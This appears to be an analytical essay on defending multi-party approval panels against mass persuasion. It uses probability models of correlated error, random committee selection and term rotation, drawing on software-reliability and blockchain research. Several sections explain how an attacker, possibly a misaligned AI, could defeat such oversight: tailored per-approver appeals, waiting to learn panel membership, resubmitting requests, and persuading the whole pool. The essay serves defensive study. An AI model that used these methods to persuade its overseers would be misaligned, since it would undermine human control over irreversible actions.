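# Diversity, rotation and random selection of approvers as defenses against mass persuasion

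## What approval panels do and how persuasion defeats them

Multi-party approval requires several people to consent before an action can go ahead. Its best-known form is the two-person rule, under which no individual, however senior, can carry out the action alone. Organizations use multi-party approval for releasing nuclear weapons, making very large payments and changing the credentials that control important computer systems. It relies on the assumption that someone who wants a harmful action approved may be able to bribe, frighten or mislead one approver, but is unlikely to succeed with several at the same time. AI systems that can hold persuasive conversations with thousands of people at once make that assumption less safe than it was.

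### A request that three officers must sign

Suppose a government agency holds the only copy of a records archive, and an administrator asks to erase it. Nobody can reverse an erasure, so the agency requires three officers to sign the request first. An approver is anyone whose consent the agency requires in this way. The pool is the twelve officers with the training and clearance to serve. The panel is the three who decide this request, and the threshold is the number of them who must agree.

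Here the threshold is three of three, so a single officer who refuses can save the archive. An agency might instead accept two of three so that work could continue when one officer was ill, but an attacker would then need only two signatures, and one officer's refusal would no longer stop the request. Some organizations also keep an emergency override, or break-glass access, which lets fewer people, or one person, act without the normal approvals. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes an audited override for situations such as a threat to human life.

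### Bribery, threats, deception and persuasion

A compromised approver is one who will consent to a harmful request because of bribery, threat, deception or persuasion. People who study espionage have a similar list of reasons people betray secrets. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces the acronym MICE (money, ideology, compromise or coercion, ego) to the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. Money corresponds to bribery, coercion to threat, and ideology roughly to persuasion.

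*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) distinguishes incentives, which change the reality a person faces, from persuasion, which changes the person's beliefs about a reality that stays the same. An officer who is bribed or threatened into approving the archive's erasure still knows that it ought to survive. Deception also changes beliefs, but an officer who signs after being falsely told that a second copy exists would refuse on learning the truth. An officer under sincere persuasion may know that there is only one copy, but has come to think that erasing it is right.

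*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) categorises influence differently. It uses "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change a belief or behaviour. Within persuasion, it distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which bypasses a person's capacity to reason. It treats deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, as a kind of manipulation. Rational persuasion and manipulation can be hard to separate in practice, since a case for erasing the archive could mix true statements, false ones and convenient omissions. But for an approval panel, it matters a good deal whether an approver would withdraw approval on seeing the facts.

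Persuasion is harder to detect than bribery or coercion. Bribes leave money to trace, and a threatened officer has a reason to ask for help. A persuaded officer has nothing to hide and will honestly tell an investigator that there were no payments or threats and that they have no regrets. Panels are also supposed to be persuaded by good arguments, and an officer convinced by bad reasons looks much like one convinced by good ones. An investigator can tell them apart only by judging the merits of the request, which was the panel's job in the first place.

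A persuaded approver also doesn't need to be paid. Espionage is a rough parallel. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) studied 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 68 percent received no payment. Money was the sole or main motive for 37 percent of that group and divided loyalties for 35 percent, while coercion made up only 2 percent of all the motives recorded for them. Gwendolyn and Walter Kendall Myers spied for Cuba for three decades out of commitment to its revolution and took no money.

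These figures should be discounted somewhat, because a quarter of the recent offenders never managed to pass anything on, which probably explains why some were not paid, and because a loyalty rooted in family or homeland does not come from a persuader. They still suggest that people in trusted positions will run serious risks, unpaid, for something they believe. An approver runs a much smaller risk, because signing requests is part of the job, while the Myerses were committing a crime and had to hide it.

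A persuaded approver may also recruit others, and sincerity probably helps. *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019) reports that higher confidence made people more persuasive face to face. Its experiments, which involved 688 people in all, used noisy feedback to shift participants' confidence in how well they had done on a demanding mental task. Participants were talking up their own test results, so this is only weak evidence about approval panels. A closer parallel comes from Herbig's records, where 40 percent of the recent offenders who had been recruited came in through family or friends rather than a foreign intelligence service.

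People have also organized publicly on behalf of an AI model. When OpenAI replaced its chat model GPT-4o, users campaigned to keep it under the name Keep4o. In the online discussion that *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers, 6,262 items, about 11 percent, concerned collective action such as circulating petitions. The backlash led OpenAI to restore the model temporarily for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). The campaign could have arisen without any plan by the model, and users also had practical complaints about notice periods and the readiness of replacements. Still, people who had formed an attachment to the model recruited one another openly and without pay.

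A persuaded officer will give reasons openly, which can work against the attacker because a colleague who has not heard the case before can look for holes in it. The persuaded officer also has reason to yield to a good counterargument, which a bribed officer does not. One persuaded approver on a panel of three may therefore be easier to correct than one bribed approver, provided that the other two got their views from other sources.

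### A few officers or the whole pool

A targeted attack tries to compromise a few chosen approvers. It suits an adaptive attacker, one who learns who is on the panel and then chooses whom to approach. Mass persuasion reaches most or all of the pool of possible approvers at once, and can include conversations tailored to each person. An attacker who can do that has little need to know who is on the panel.

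Suppose the agency in the archive example draws three of its twelve officers at random after the attacker has finished work. If the attacker has bribed three officers, those three will form the panel in one draw out of 220. If a message has persuaded nine of the twelve, all three panel members will be persuaded officers in 84 draws out of 220, or 38 percent. A briber who went from three officers to nine would pay roughly three times as much and create six more people who might confess, whereas six more conversations with an AI system would cost a persuader very little.

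A persuader can mislead a whole panel without addressing each approver separately. Approvers who share sources, beliefs or tools tend to be misled together, which is called correlated influence. It can arise from a common briefing or from an AI assistant that they all consult. If three approvers each err independently one time in ten, all three will err together one time in a thousand. A shared source that misleads them all together can raise that rate to one in ten.

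It is less certain that AI systems can reach a whole pool in this way than that they can persuade someone who is already listening. In one experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) raised the share of people signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but they paid participants and suspect that getting people to engage is the main bottleneck. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) contains a similar caution about reaching the intended targets. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found little evidence so far of AI-generated content manipulating people at scale, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Approvers may be easier to reach than the public, since an officer who consults an AI assistant at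 work is already engaging with it. Researchers now treat AI persuasion of overseers as a real threat. Most of the eight experts whom Levy and colleagues surveyed rated persuasion among their top concerns about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from those its developers intended.

### What quorum rules check

Ordinary quorum rules test whether the signers are different people. They leave aside whether those people got their views from the same place. Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, sets out a detailed example for actions that AI agents request. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper that one person has submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and not a standard. Its sample policy names a program officer, an authorizing official and an inspector general, and requires all three to sign. Before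 the action can proceed, software checks that:

- every signature is valid and covers exactly the same action
- every signer appears on the list in the right role
- the signers are different people, and none of them made the request
- their cryptographic keys differ, which catches one device enrolled under two names
- enough people have signed, in the right order where the policy sets one
- the signatures carry times within a set period of the first, by default 900 seconds

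Any failed check blocks the action. These checks are strong against a forger or a lone insider, but all of them would pass if the three officers had read the same misleading briefing.

Schrock acknowledges that a quorum does not defeat collusion among the required signers or the coercion of all of them at once, and that even the strictest version of the scheme cannot prove that a signer understood the request or approved it voluntarily. The signatures do provide a permanent record of who approved what, which Schrock counts on as a deterrent. That record should deter people who think they are doing wrong, but an officer who has been persuaded that the approval is right may be glad to have it on record.

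The time limit has a similar gap. It is meant to leave an attacker little time to compromise a remaining approver once others have signed. Fifteen minutes is short for that, but an attacker can start persuading approvers before anyone signs. Levy and colleagues distinguish acute persuasion, which takes minutes or days, from gradual persuasion, which takes weeks or months. Schrock also recommends recording how long each approver looks at a request, because a very quick approval suggests that no real review took place. This may catch a careless officer, but not one who reads every page and agrees with it. Adding signers does not necessarily help either, since Schrock warns that a larger group can spread responsibility until no member feels decisive.

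Schrock's draft also recommends that, for high-value actions, later approvers see the decisions of those who signed before them, because a dishonest coordinator could show each approver a different version of the request. This makes deception harder, but it may also sway later approvers, since the third officer sees two colleagues' endorsements before reviewing the request.

NIST takes a similar view of who counts as a separate approver in its entry on dual authorization, which calls for two authorized individuals and advises organizations to consider rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. The same catalogue is much stricter about software. When an organization uses redundant filters to inspect data passing between security domains, the filters count as independent only if their underlying code differs, for instance two image filters built on different vendors' libraries, so that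 one flaw cannot disable both. The dual-authorization entry has no comparable test for the two people, who may rely on the same reports and advisers.

### Four ways to keep influences apart

Institutions have four main defenses beyond counting signatures. Approver diversity means choosing panel members who differ in institution, country, interest or information source. It relies on people who differ on paper also differing in what they read and whom they believe. Rotation means replacing approvers after a fixed term, or requiring them to leave their duties for a period. It relies on winning an approver over taking longer than the term, and on the replacement arriving unpersuaded.

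Random selection, also called sortition, fills the panel by lot from the pool. It assumes that most people in the pool still have sound judgment when the lots are drawn. Channel restriction limits the information sources or contacts that approvers share while they decide. It assumes that the harmful influence travels through those channels and has not already swayed the approvers.

Rotation and random selection mainly make it harder to know whom to approach, which hinders a briber much more than someone who can approach everybody. Diversity and channel restriction address correlated influence more directly, but cutting off contact among approvers can either protect a panel or weaken it. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (2025), a theoretical paper, identifies several classes of networks in which more communication among the people receiving messages helps the sender and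 harms the receivers. In those networks, a ban on discussion would protect the panel. But if only one of three officers has heard a bad argument, the same ban would cut that officer off from the colleagues best placed to rebut it.

Few studies test these defenses against persuasion. Levy and colleagues write that the literature has acknowledged AI persuasion as a threat to human control but has not yet studied it systematically. Experiments measure how much a conversation with an AI system persuades individuals, but the participants are mostly paid volunteers with no duty to refuse anything. Most research on rotation, random selection and mixed panels concerns bribery, fraud or publicity, so it applies to persuasion only by analogy. The analogy is fairly good for defenses that hide the approvers' names from an attacker who can reach only a few of them, but poor for defenses that rely on each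 extra bribe costing money and creating another witness.

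## Probability models of diverse panels and shared influence

A panel fails when enough of its members consent to a harmful request. How often this happens depends on how easy each member is to mislead and on how often their mistakes coincide. Engineers face the same problem with backup equipment and software written in several versions. Their probability models apply to approvers if a persuasive appeal replaces the input that makes a program fail.

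### One correlation for the whole panel

Suppose an appeal misleads each approver with probability p, and all k members of the panel must agree. If their mistakes are independent, the panel fails with probability p^k. With p = 0.1, this probability is 0.001 for three approvers, as already given, and 0.0001 for four.

Now suppose that on a fraction ρ of occasions the approvers all take their view from a single source, and so are right or wrong together. The rest of the time they judge independently. The probability of failure becomes

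ρp + (1 − ρ)p^k

In this model ρ is also the correlation between any two approvers' errors. It is 0 when they err independently and 1 when they always err together. With ρ = 0.2, a panel of three fails with probability 0.0208, about 21 times the probability for three independent approvers. Nearly all of that comes from the term ρp, which stays at 0.02 however many approvers there are. Adding a fourth approver lowers the failure probability only to 0.0201, while halving ρ instead lowers it to 0.0109.

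Reliability engineers call such events common-cause failures. In the simplest model, the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables every component at once, and the rest are independent. With β = 0.2 and the other numbers as before, the probability that three components fail together is about 0.0205, almost the same as in the panel formula. Common causes are the main reason redundant safety systems in nuclear plants become unavailable. Risk assessments of those plants mostly use more detailed models, with separate parameters for two, three or more components failing together.

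The extra parameters matter because the correlation between two approvers does not determine how often a larger panel fails. Suppose that 36 percent of appeals are strong, that each strong appeal misleads each approver independently 28 percent of the time, and that the other appeals never work. Each approver still errs one time in ten, and the correlation between any two is still 0.2. But a panel of three now fails 0.8 percent of the time instead of 2.1 percent, and a panel of ten fails about once in a million requests instead of once in fifty. The failure rate has a floor of ρp only if some influence misleads every approver at once. A false entry in the only available records might do that, while an argument that each approver weighs separately might not.

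### Appeals that work better than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, also doubted that a single correlation could capture how programs fail together. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. In place of one correlation, they used a function, θ(x), for the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. For approvers, θ(x) is the pool's susceptibility to appeal x, meaning the share of its members who would fall for it.

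Suppose an agency picks two approvers independently from a large pool, and both receive the same appeal. They have never met and share no sources, so for any particular appeal the chance that both fall for it is θ(x)². Averaged over all the appeals that might arrive, the probability that both fail is

p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average susceptibility and Var(θ) is its variance from appeal to appeal. A variance cannot be negative, so the pair fails at least as often as independence would predict. The two rates are equal only if every appeal works equally well. The reason is that one approver's mistake is evidence that the appeal was a strong one, which makes a second mistake more likely.

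Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one shared condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, both coins land tails 26 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if they were independent. This gap is small, but it can be very large when failures are rare and concentrated on a few difficult cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs. Two such programs fail together on 0.37 percent, about 110 times the 0.0034 percent that independence would give. If one program fails on an input, the other fails on it 64 percent of the time.

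Approvers with the same training may find the same bad argument convincing even if each reads it alone, so separating them does not make their mistakes independent.

The effect of adding approvers depends on how many must agree. An appeal that convinces 60 percent of the pool wins over all three members of a panel 22 percent of the time, but at least two of the three 65 percent of the time. It wins over a majority of a five-member panel 68 percent of the time. Under majority voting, a larger panel is worse against any appeal that convinces more than half the pool, and better against weaker ones. Eckhardt and Lee construct a case in which seven software versions fail less often than any larger or smaller number. If everyone must agree, each extra approver can only help, though perhaps by very little.

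### Drawing approvers from two groups

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. For approvers, the counterpart is to take one member from group A and another from group B, where the groups might be two institutions or two professions. If both receive the same appeal, they both fail with probability

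pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same appeals tend to work on both groups, and negative if appeals that work well on one tend to work badly on the other. A negative covariance makes the mixed pair safer than two independent approvers.

Suppose two appeals are equally likely. One, perhaps about saving money, convinces members of group A with probability 0.19 and members of group B with probability 0.01. The other, perhaps about protecting privacy, reverses these probabilities. Everyone has an average susceptibility of 0.1, so two independent approvers would both be convinced 1 percent of the time. Two members of the same group are both convinced 1.81 percent of the time, because the variance in their susceptibility across appeals adds 0.0081 to the 0.01. For a mixed pair, the covariance is −0.0081, so both are convinced only 0.19 percent of the time.

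A diverse panel can still fail more often than a uniform one if the newcomers are easier to persuade. Suppose members of a third group fall for the two appeals with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6. They are more vulnerable to the second appeal, while group A is more vulnerable to the first. Even so, a pair with one member from each group fails 2.2 percent of the time, compared with 1.81 percent for two members of group A. An agency that brings in outsiders with little expertise could raise its failure rate in this way without noticing.

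Diversity is also less dependable when approval doesn't have to be unanimous. Littlewood and Miller proved that when one working version is enough to prevent failure and the available methods are equally good, the best design spreads the versions as evenly as possible over the methods. This case is like a panel on which one refusal stops the action. They found no simple rule for systems that need two working versions out of three, and Littlewood and colleagues note that diversity can make those systems worse.

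A small example shows how this can happen on a panel. Suppose three appeals each arrive 5 percent of the time, and harmless ones arrive the rest of the time. The first appeal always convinces groups A and B, the second B and C, and the third A and C. Each group is then fooled 10 percent of the time. A panel with one member from each group never approves unanimously, but two of its three members approve 15 percent of the time. Three members of group A would approve together 10 percent of the time, whether the rule requires unanimity or only two approvals.

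### Tailored appeals

So far both approvers have received the same appeal, chosen at random. Someone who can talk to each approver separately can instead send each one the appeal that works best on that approver. Each approver then fails with probability 0.19, and both members of any pair fail with probability 0.19², or 3.61 percent.

| Appeals sent | Two approvers from one group | One from each group |
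|---|---|---|
| One appeal for both, picked at random | 1.81% | 0.19% |
| One appeal for both, picked by the attacker | 3.61% | 0.19% |
| The best appeal for each approver | 3.61% | 3.61% |

Tailoring doubles the uniform pair's failure rate and multiplies the mixed pair's by 19. The covariance that protected the mixed pair came from giving two different people the same message, so it disappears when each person receives a different one. Diversity therefore protects well against a misleading broadcast or a common briefing, even one the attacker chose carefully, but not against well-targeted private conversations.

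A mixed panel still forces the attacker to learn which appeal works on which approver. If the attacker independently guesses each approver's weak point correctly 70 percent of the time, a mixed pair fails 1.85 percent of the time, about the same as a uniform pair facing one random appeal. Drawing approvers by lot can make guessing harder, unless the attacker can approach the whole pool. In a conversation, though, a persuader may not need to guess, because an approver's replies can reveal which arguments are working. An attacker who tells different people different stories also risks exposure if they compare notes. For example, an officer who has heard that the archive is too expensive to keep may wonder why a colleague heard only about privacy.

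### Programs written at two universities

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

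Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. That difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Using programmers from different universities gave little protection against shared faults. In the researchers' preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed on 2,297 tests and one Irvine program on 936. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on about two tests, but they did so on 325. Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero and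 forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. The student with the most experience of real-time systems wrote a program containing several faults that other programs shared.

The result was controversial among supporters of N-version programming, and the researchers later answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson had cautioned that they had tested one fairly small problem, and that several versions could still be more reliable than one. Littlewood and colleagues report that, in the same data, groups of three versions deciding by majority were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups were worse than some individual programs.

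Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies and found similar results. They gave the agents the original specification and obtained 48 programs that passed the entry test. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agents and both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that encloses them. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

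These experiments are good evidence against assuming that people from separate institutions err independently. They are weaker evidence about how large the correlation would be among approvers facing a persuader. The inputs were random, so an attacker who chose inputs to cause failures could produce more joint failures than the experiments did. But approvers, unlike the programs, can sometimes discuss a case before voting, and discussion may expose a bad argument as well as spread it. The experiments also give little reason to expect a negative covariance to arise by itself. Littlewood and Miller estimated a positive correlation between the difficulties of two sets of programs from Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative correlation only in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, a case that Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived.

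### Estimating the correlation when failures are rare

An agency would need to observe joint failures to estimate ρ, but these are rare among good approvers. Suppose it sends 300 harmful test requests to a pair of officers, each of whom wrongly approves 1 percent of such requests. With ρ = 0.2, both officers approve about 0.2 percent, 21 times the rate expected if they erred independently. Yet the test would show no joint approvals 54 percent of the time, and the agency might easily conclude that the officers were independent.

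Longer tests soon become impractical. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99 percent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses requires about 4,600 trials without a failure. For a limit of once in 10,000 uses, it requires about 46,000. At one test request every working day, the shorter test would last about 18 years, and most of the officers would have left by then. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare, and that subjective arguments are also too weak to justify it.

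Variance and covariance are no easier to measure. An agency would have to estimate θ for many appeals, trying each one on many approvers. It could not try every appeal an attacker might invent, and the approvers might learn to recognize the tests.

Tests on ordinary cases can also understate how strongly failures are correlated on difficult ones. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by twelve AI models on 224 problems. Its measure of excess joint failure, which is zero under independence, averaged 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases such as the largest permitted values. Majority voting among five programs achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and 24 percent when all five came from the same model. If approvers behave like these programs,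 their mistakes will coincide most often on unusual requests, which are probably the ones an attacker would choose.

Safety analysts often resort to judgment when estimating dependence. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, a widely used method for estimating operator error in nuclear plants, sorts the dependence between two actions into five levels. Its formula for moderate dependence puts the probability of a second error after a first at (1 + 6p)/7, the same as in the shared-source model with ρ = 1/7. The method's developers documented no technical basis for such values, and their handbook recommended revising them as data became available. Some analysts also set a minimum probability that a whole series of human actions fails, and use it whenever they calculate a lower one.

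If every member of an approval panel must agree, the panel cannot fail more often than the member who is hardest to mislead. Calculating this upper bound does not require an estimate of ρ. An agency can measure that member's failure rate with appeals written for them, using far fewer trials than it would need to measure joint failures. A hundred trials would be enough to estimate a rate of 19 percent to within about 8 percentage points.

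## Models of an attacker with a limited budget facing drawn or rotating panels

How much random selection and rotation help depends on the attacker's budget, meaning the number of people the attacker can keep compromised at once.

### Three approvers from a pool of sixty

Suppose an attacker has already compromised m of the N officers in a pool. The agency then draws a panel of k officers by lot, and all of them must agree. If C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from N, the attacker controls every seat with probability

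C(m,k) / C(N,k)

If three officers are drawn at random from 60, six of whom are compromised, the probability that all three are compromised is about 0.06 percent (20 of 34,220 possible panels). If the same three officers handled every request and the attacker knew their names, compromising those three would always be enough.

| Compromised officers out of 60 | Attacker wins if all three must agree | Attacker wins if two of three are enough |
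|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.003% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.06% | 2.4% |
| 15 | 1.3% | 15% |
| 30 | 12% | 50% |
| 45 | 41% | 85% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

For an even chance against a unanimous panel, the attacker needs 48 compromised officers, 16 times as many as against a known panel.

### An attacker who waits for the draw

An adaptive attacker can wait until the agency announces the panel and then approach its three members. Decentralized Thoughts, a blog about distributed computing, describes the same problem in computer networks where a small random committee decides for everyone. Once the attacker knows the members, bribing the committee is much easier than bribing a third of the network.

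The cryptocurrency Algorand avoids this by keeping each committee secret until its members vote. Its users must agree on a shared list of payments, and random committees vote on each addition. Gilad, Hemo and colleagues (2017), in *Algorand*, describe the procedure:

1. Every user has a secret key and a matching public key, chosen well before the lottery. The network then publishes a random number, the seed.
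2. Each user's computer combines the seed with the secret key. This produces a second number, which looks random to everyone else, and a proof that the calculation was correct. If the number falls in a certain range, the user is on the committee.
3. Nobody else knows who has won. Without the secret keys, an attacker can only guess.
4. Each member broadcasts one signed message containing a vote and the proof of membership, which anyone can check with the public key.
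5. A new lottery picks a different committee for the next step. The earlier members have no further part in the decision, so compromising them gains nothing.

An attacker could still compromise members just after they vote and have them sign a contradictory message. Decentralized Thoughts explains that each member can prevent this by signing with a key that works for only one round and then erasing it.

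A human office could copy much of this. It could draw the panel after the requester has submitted a final text, tell only the three officers that they were chosen, collect their decisions separately and publish their names once all three have answered. Athenian courts drew their jurors on the morning of the trial, which similarly left little time to approach them. The office could also make each decision final, so that nobody gains by trying to persuade an officer who has already refused.

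Other parts are harder to copy. Software can vote within seconds, but an officer may need two days to read a file, and colleagues may notice who is reading it. Panel members also cannot discuss the request if they do not know one another's names.

A lottery in which people select themselves also produces panels of varying size. If each of 60 officers had a one-in-twenty chance of serving, the average panel would have three members, but 42 percent of panels would have fewer. A small office would do better to have a clerk or a computer draw exactly three names. But whoever controls that draw will know the names and might rig it, as officials have done with some systems for assigning cases at random.

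Keeping a panel's membership secret hinders a persuader much less than a briber. Suppose a panel of three is drawn from 60 officers, and each conversation has an independent one-in-two chance of winning an officer over. An attacker who knows the panel can talk to its three members and will win over all of them 12.5 percent of the time. An attacker who does not know the panel can get the same chance by talking to all 60 officers. A briber would have to pay up to 20 times as much to do this, while an AI system would need 57 more conversations. The main remaining protection is that any of the 57 additional officers might report the approach.

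### An attacker who asks again

A failed request may cost the attacker little. If the agency draws a new panel each time, the small chance of a fully compromised panel builds up. With six compromised officers out of 60, the probability that at least one of 1,000 draws produces such a panel is

1 − (1 − 0.000584)^1000

or about 44 percent. If two of three approvals are enough, the attacker has a better than even chance after only 29 draws.

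A thousand requests to erase the same archive would attract attention, since almost every panel would include an honest officer who could refuse and report it. But an attacker who learns who is on a panel before it decides could withdraw the request whenever the panel includes an honest officer. Each withdrawal would look like an administrator changing their mind and would leave no refusal on record.

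*Can a Public Blockchain Keep a Secret?* (Benhamouda, Gentry and colleagues, 2020) accounts for this kind of attack. Its model lets the attacker rerun the lottery, see how many compromised participants have won, and stop when satisfied. The committees are large enough to withstand 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) reruns.

An agency with 60 officers cannot do that, but it can limit the number of draws. It could send a resubmitted request back to its original panel and treat a withdrawal after the draw as a refusal. Requiring unanimous approval from a larger panel also helps. With five members, the attacker gains control in about one draw in 910,000, and 1,000 draws raise the chance to only 0.1 percent.

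These figures assume that the number of compromised officers stays at six. That number may rise when the attacker relies on persuasion, because officers usually give reasons for refusing, and the attacker can use those reasons to improve the next appeal.

### An attacker who reaches the whole pool

Now suppose a message reaches all 60 officers and misleads each of them independently with probability p. A panel of three that must be unanimous fails with probability p³, whether the agency draws its members by lot or uses the same three every time. Random selection works by preventing the attacker from targeting only the people who will serve, so it doesn't help when the attacker approaches everyone.

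An attacker who can reach much of the pool, but not all of it, falls in between. If the message reaches a share r of a large pool, drawing the panel by lot cuts the chance of success to about r³ of what it would be against a known panel. The draw makes success a thousand times less likely if the message reaches a tenth of the pool, eight times less likely if it reaches half, and only about a quarter less likely if it reaches 90 percent.

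Under majority voting, adding members raises the failure rate once p exceeds one half, because a larger panel reflects the pool more accurately. At p = 0.6, the rate is 65 percent with three members, 79 percent with 15 and about 98 percent with 101. Requiring unanimous approval would cut the rate for 15 members to 0.05 percent, but only if their errors were independent.

Designers of drawn committees usually assume that no one can attack the whole pool. Gilad and colleagues assume that an attacker can corrupt any particular users, but that honest users always hold more than two thirds of the money. That is reasonable for a currency, because an attacker would need to buy or steal a large part of it. An agency whose officers all consult the same AI assistant has no comparable reason to assume that most of them are safe from an attacker.

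### How large a drawn committee must be

Published designs show how quickly the required size grows with the attacker's share of the pool. Benhamouda and colleagues designed committees to hold a secret, such as a signing key, in pieces. Roughly half the members must cooperate to use it. Compromised members must therefore be too few to use the key alone, and honest members must be numerous enough to use it without them. These are the expected sizes:

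| Attacker's share of participants | Expected committee size |
|---|---|
| 5% | 889 |
| 10% | 1,556 |
| 15% | 3,068 |
| 20% | 7,759 |
| 25% | 38,557 |
| 30% | impossible |

The limit on the attacker's share of participants is about 29 percent, lower than one half, because of how the committee keeps its membership secret. A first committee, drawn by lot, nominates the members of a second one, which holds the key. If the attacker controls a share f of the participants, compromised nominators fill a share f of the seats with accomplices. Honest nominators choose at random, so they unknowingly fill another f(1 − f) with compromised members. The compromised share of the second committee reaches one half when f is 1 − √0.5, or about 0.29.

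Other designs follow the same pattern. The design by Gilad and colleagues needs about 2,000 committee members for most steps when dishonest participants hold 20 percent of the money, and the number grows quickly as that share approaches one third. The final step uses 10,000. Benhamouda, Blum and colleagues (2023) report in *Analyzing the Real-World Security of the Algorand Blockchain* that expected committee sizes ranged from 20 to 6,000 in the version of Algorand running in 2023. They found the overall design sound, but could not prove a strong guarantee that Algorand would keep running through some network delays.

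The committee size needed also depends on how many compromised members the committee can tolerate. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (Dang, Dinh and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who controls 25 percent of a network. If a committee can tolerate just under a third of its members being compromised, it needs more than 600 members to keep the risk of exceeding that limit below about one in a million. If it can tolerate just under half, 80 members are enough.

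These committees are large partly because they must keep working while some members try to obstruct them. A panel that only had to block harmful requests could be much smaller. If approval had to be unanimous, a panel drawn directly from a large pool could meet the table's standard with 45 members when 5 percent of the pool is compromised, and with 96 when 25 percent is. But about 90 percent of those 45-member panels would include at least one compromised member, who could veto every legitimate request.

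### Replacing approvers after a fixed term

Rotation works differently, by limiting the time an attacker has with each officer. Suppose an attacker wins over officers in post at a rate λ of 5 percent a month, and every replacement arrives uncompromised. An officer who has served t months is then compromised with probability 1 − e^(−λt). If terms last T months and officers are spread evenly through them, the average share of serving officers who are compromised is

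1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

The share is about 42 percent with 24-month terms, 25 percent with 12-month terms and 7 percent with 3-month terms. For short terms it is close to λT/2, so halving the term roughly halves the share.

For an irreversible action, the panel's average risk of being compromised matters less than its peak risk. An attacker who wants to erase an archive needs to control the panel only once, and can wait until the officers' terms are about to end. If three officers start 24-month terms together, the chance that all three are compromised by the last day is 34 percent. With 3-month terms, it is 0.27 percent. Over ten years, the attacker gets five chances against 24-month terms and 40 against 3-month terms, but the probability of succeeding at least once is 88 percent with the longer terms and 10 percent with the shorter ones.

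Staggering the three officers' 24-month terms by eight months also lowers the peak risk from 34 to 13 percent, because the attacker never faces three people who have all served for nearly two years.

Each change of membership can also give an attacker another chance to get lucky. Dang and colleagues account for this when they reshuffle computers among ten committees of 80, six at a time. Each committee passes through about twelve temporary line-ups before reaching its new membership, which raises its risk of a bad line-up to about one in 100,000.

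Short terms help less if some replacements arrive already compromised. If 30 percent do, the average share of compromised officers is 35 percent with 3-month terms and 59 percent with 24-month terms. Cutting the term from 24 months to 3 therefore reduces the share to about three-fifths of its previous level, compared with about a sixth when no replacements arrive compromised.

The benefit of rotation disappears if the influence is equally strong in and out of post. If it reaches everyone at 5 percent a month and never wears off, 70 percent of the pool is compromised after two years, whatever the length of a term. If it reaches people at a rate λ and wears off at a rate δ, the compromised share settles at λ/(λ + δ), again whatever the length of a term. That share is one half when the two rates are equal.

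Rotation therefore protects better against bribery than against persuasion. A briber has little reason to pay people who may not serve for years, but a newspaper, a professional network or an AI assistant can influence people whether or not they are serving.

### Attackers who move from one person to another

Computer scientists use the term mobile adversary for an attacker who gives up some machines and takes over others. Ostrovsky and Yung introduced the idea in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (1991), by analogy with a spreading virus. In their model, the attacker can infect only a fixed fraction of the machines in each round, but may infect every machine at some point. They showed that a network can still compute correctly if its owners detect and clean infected machines as fast as new infections appear.

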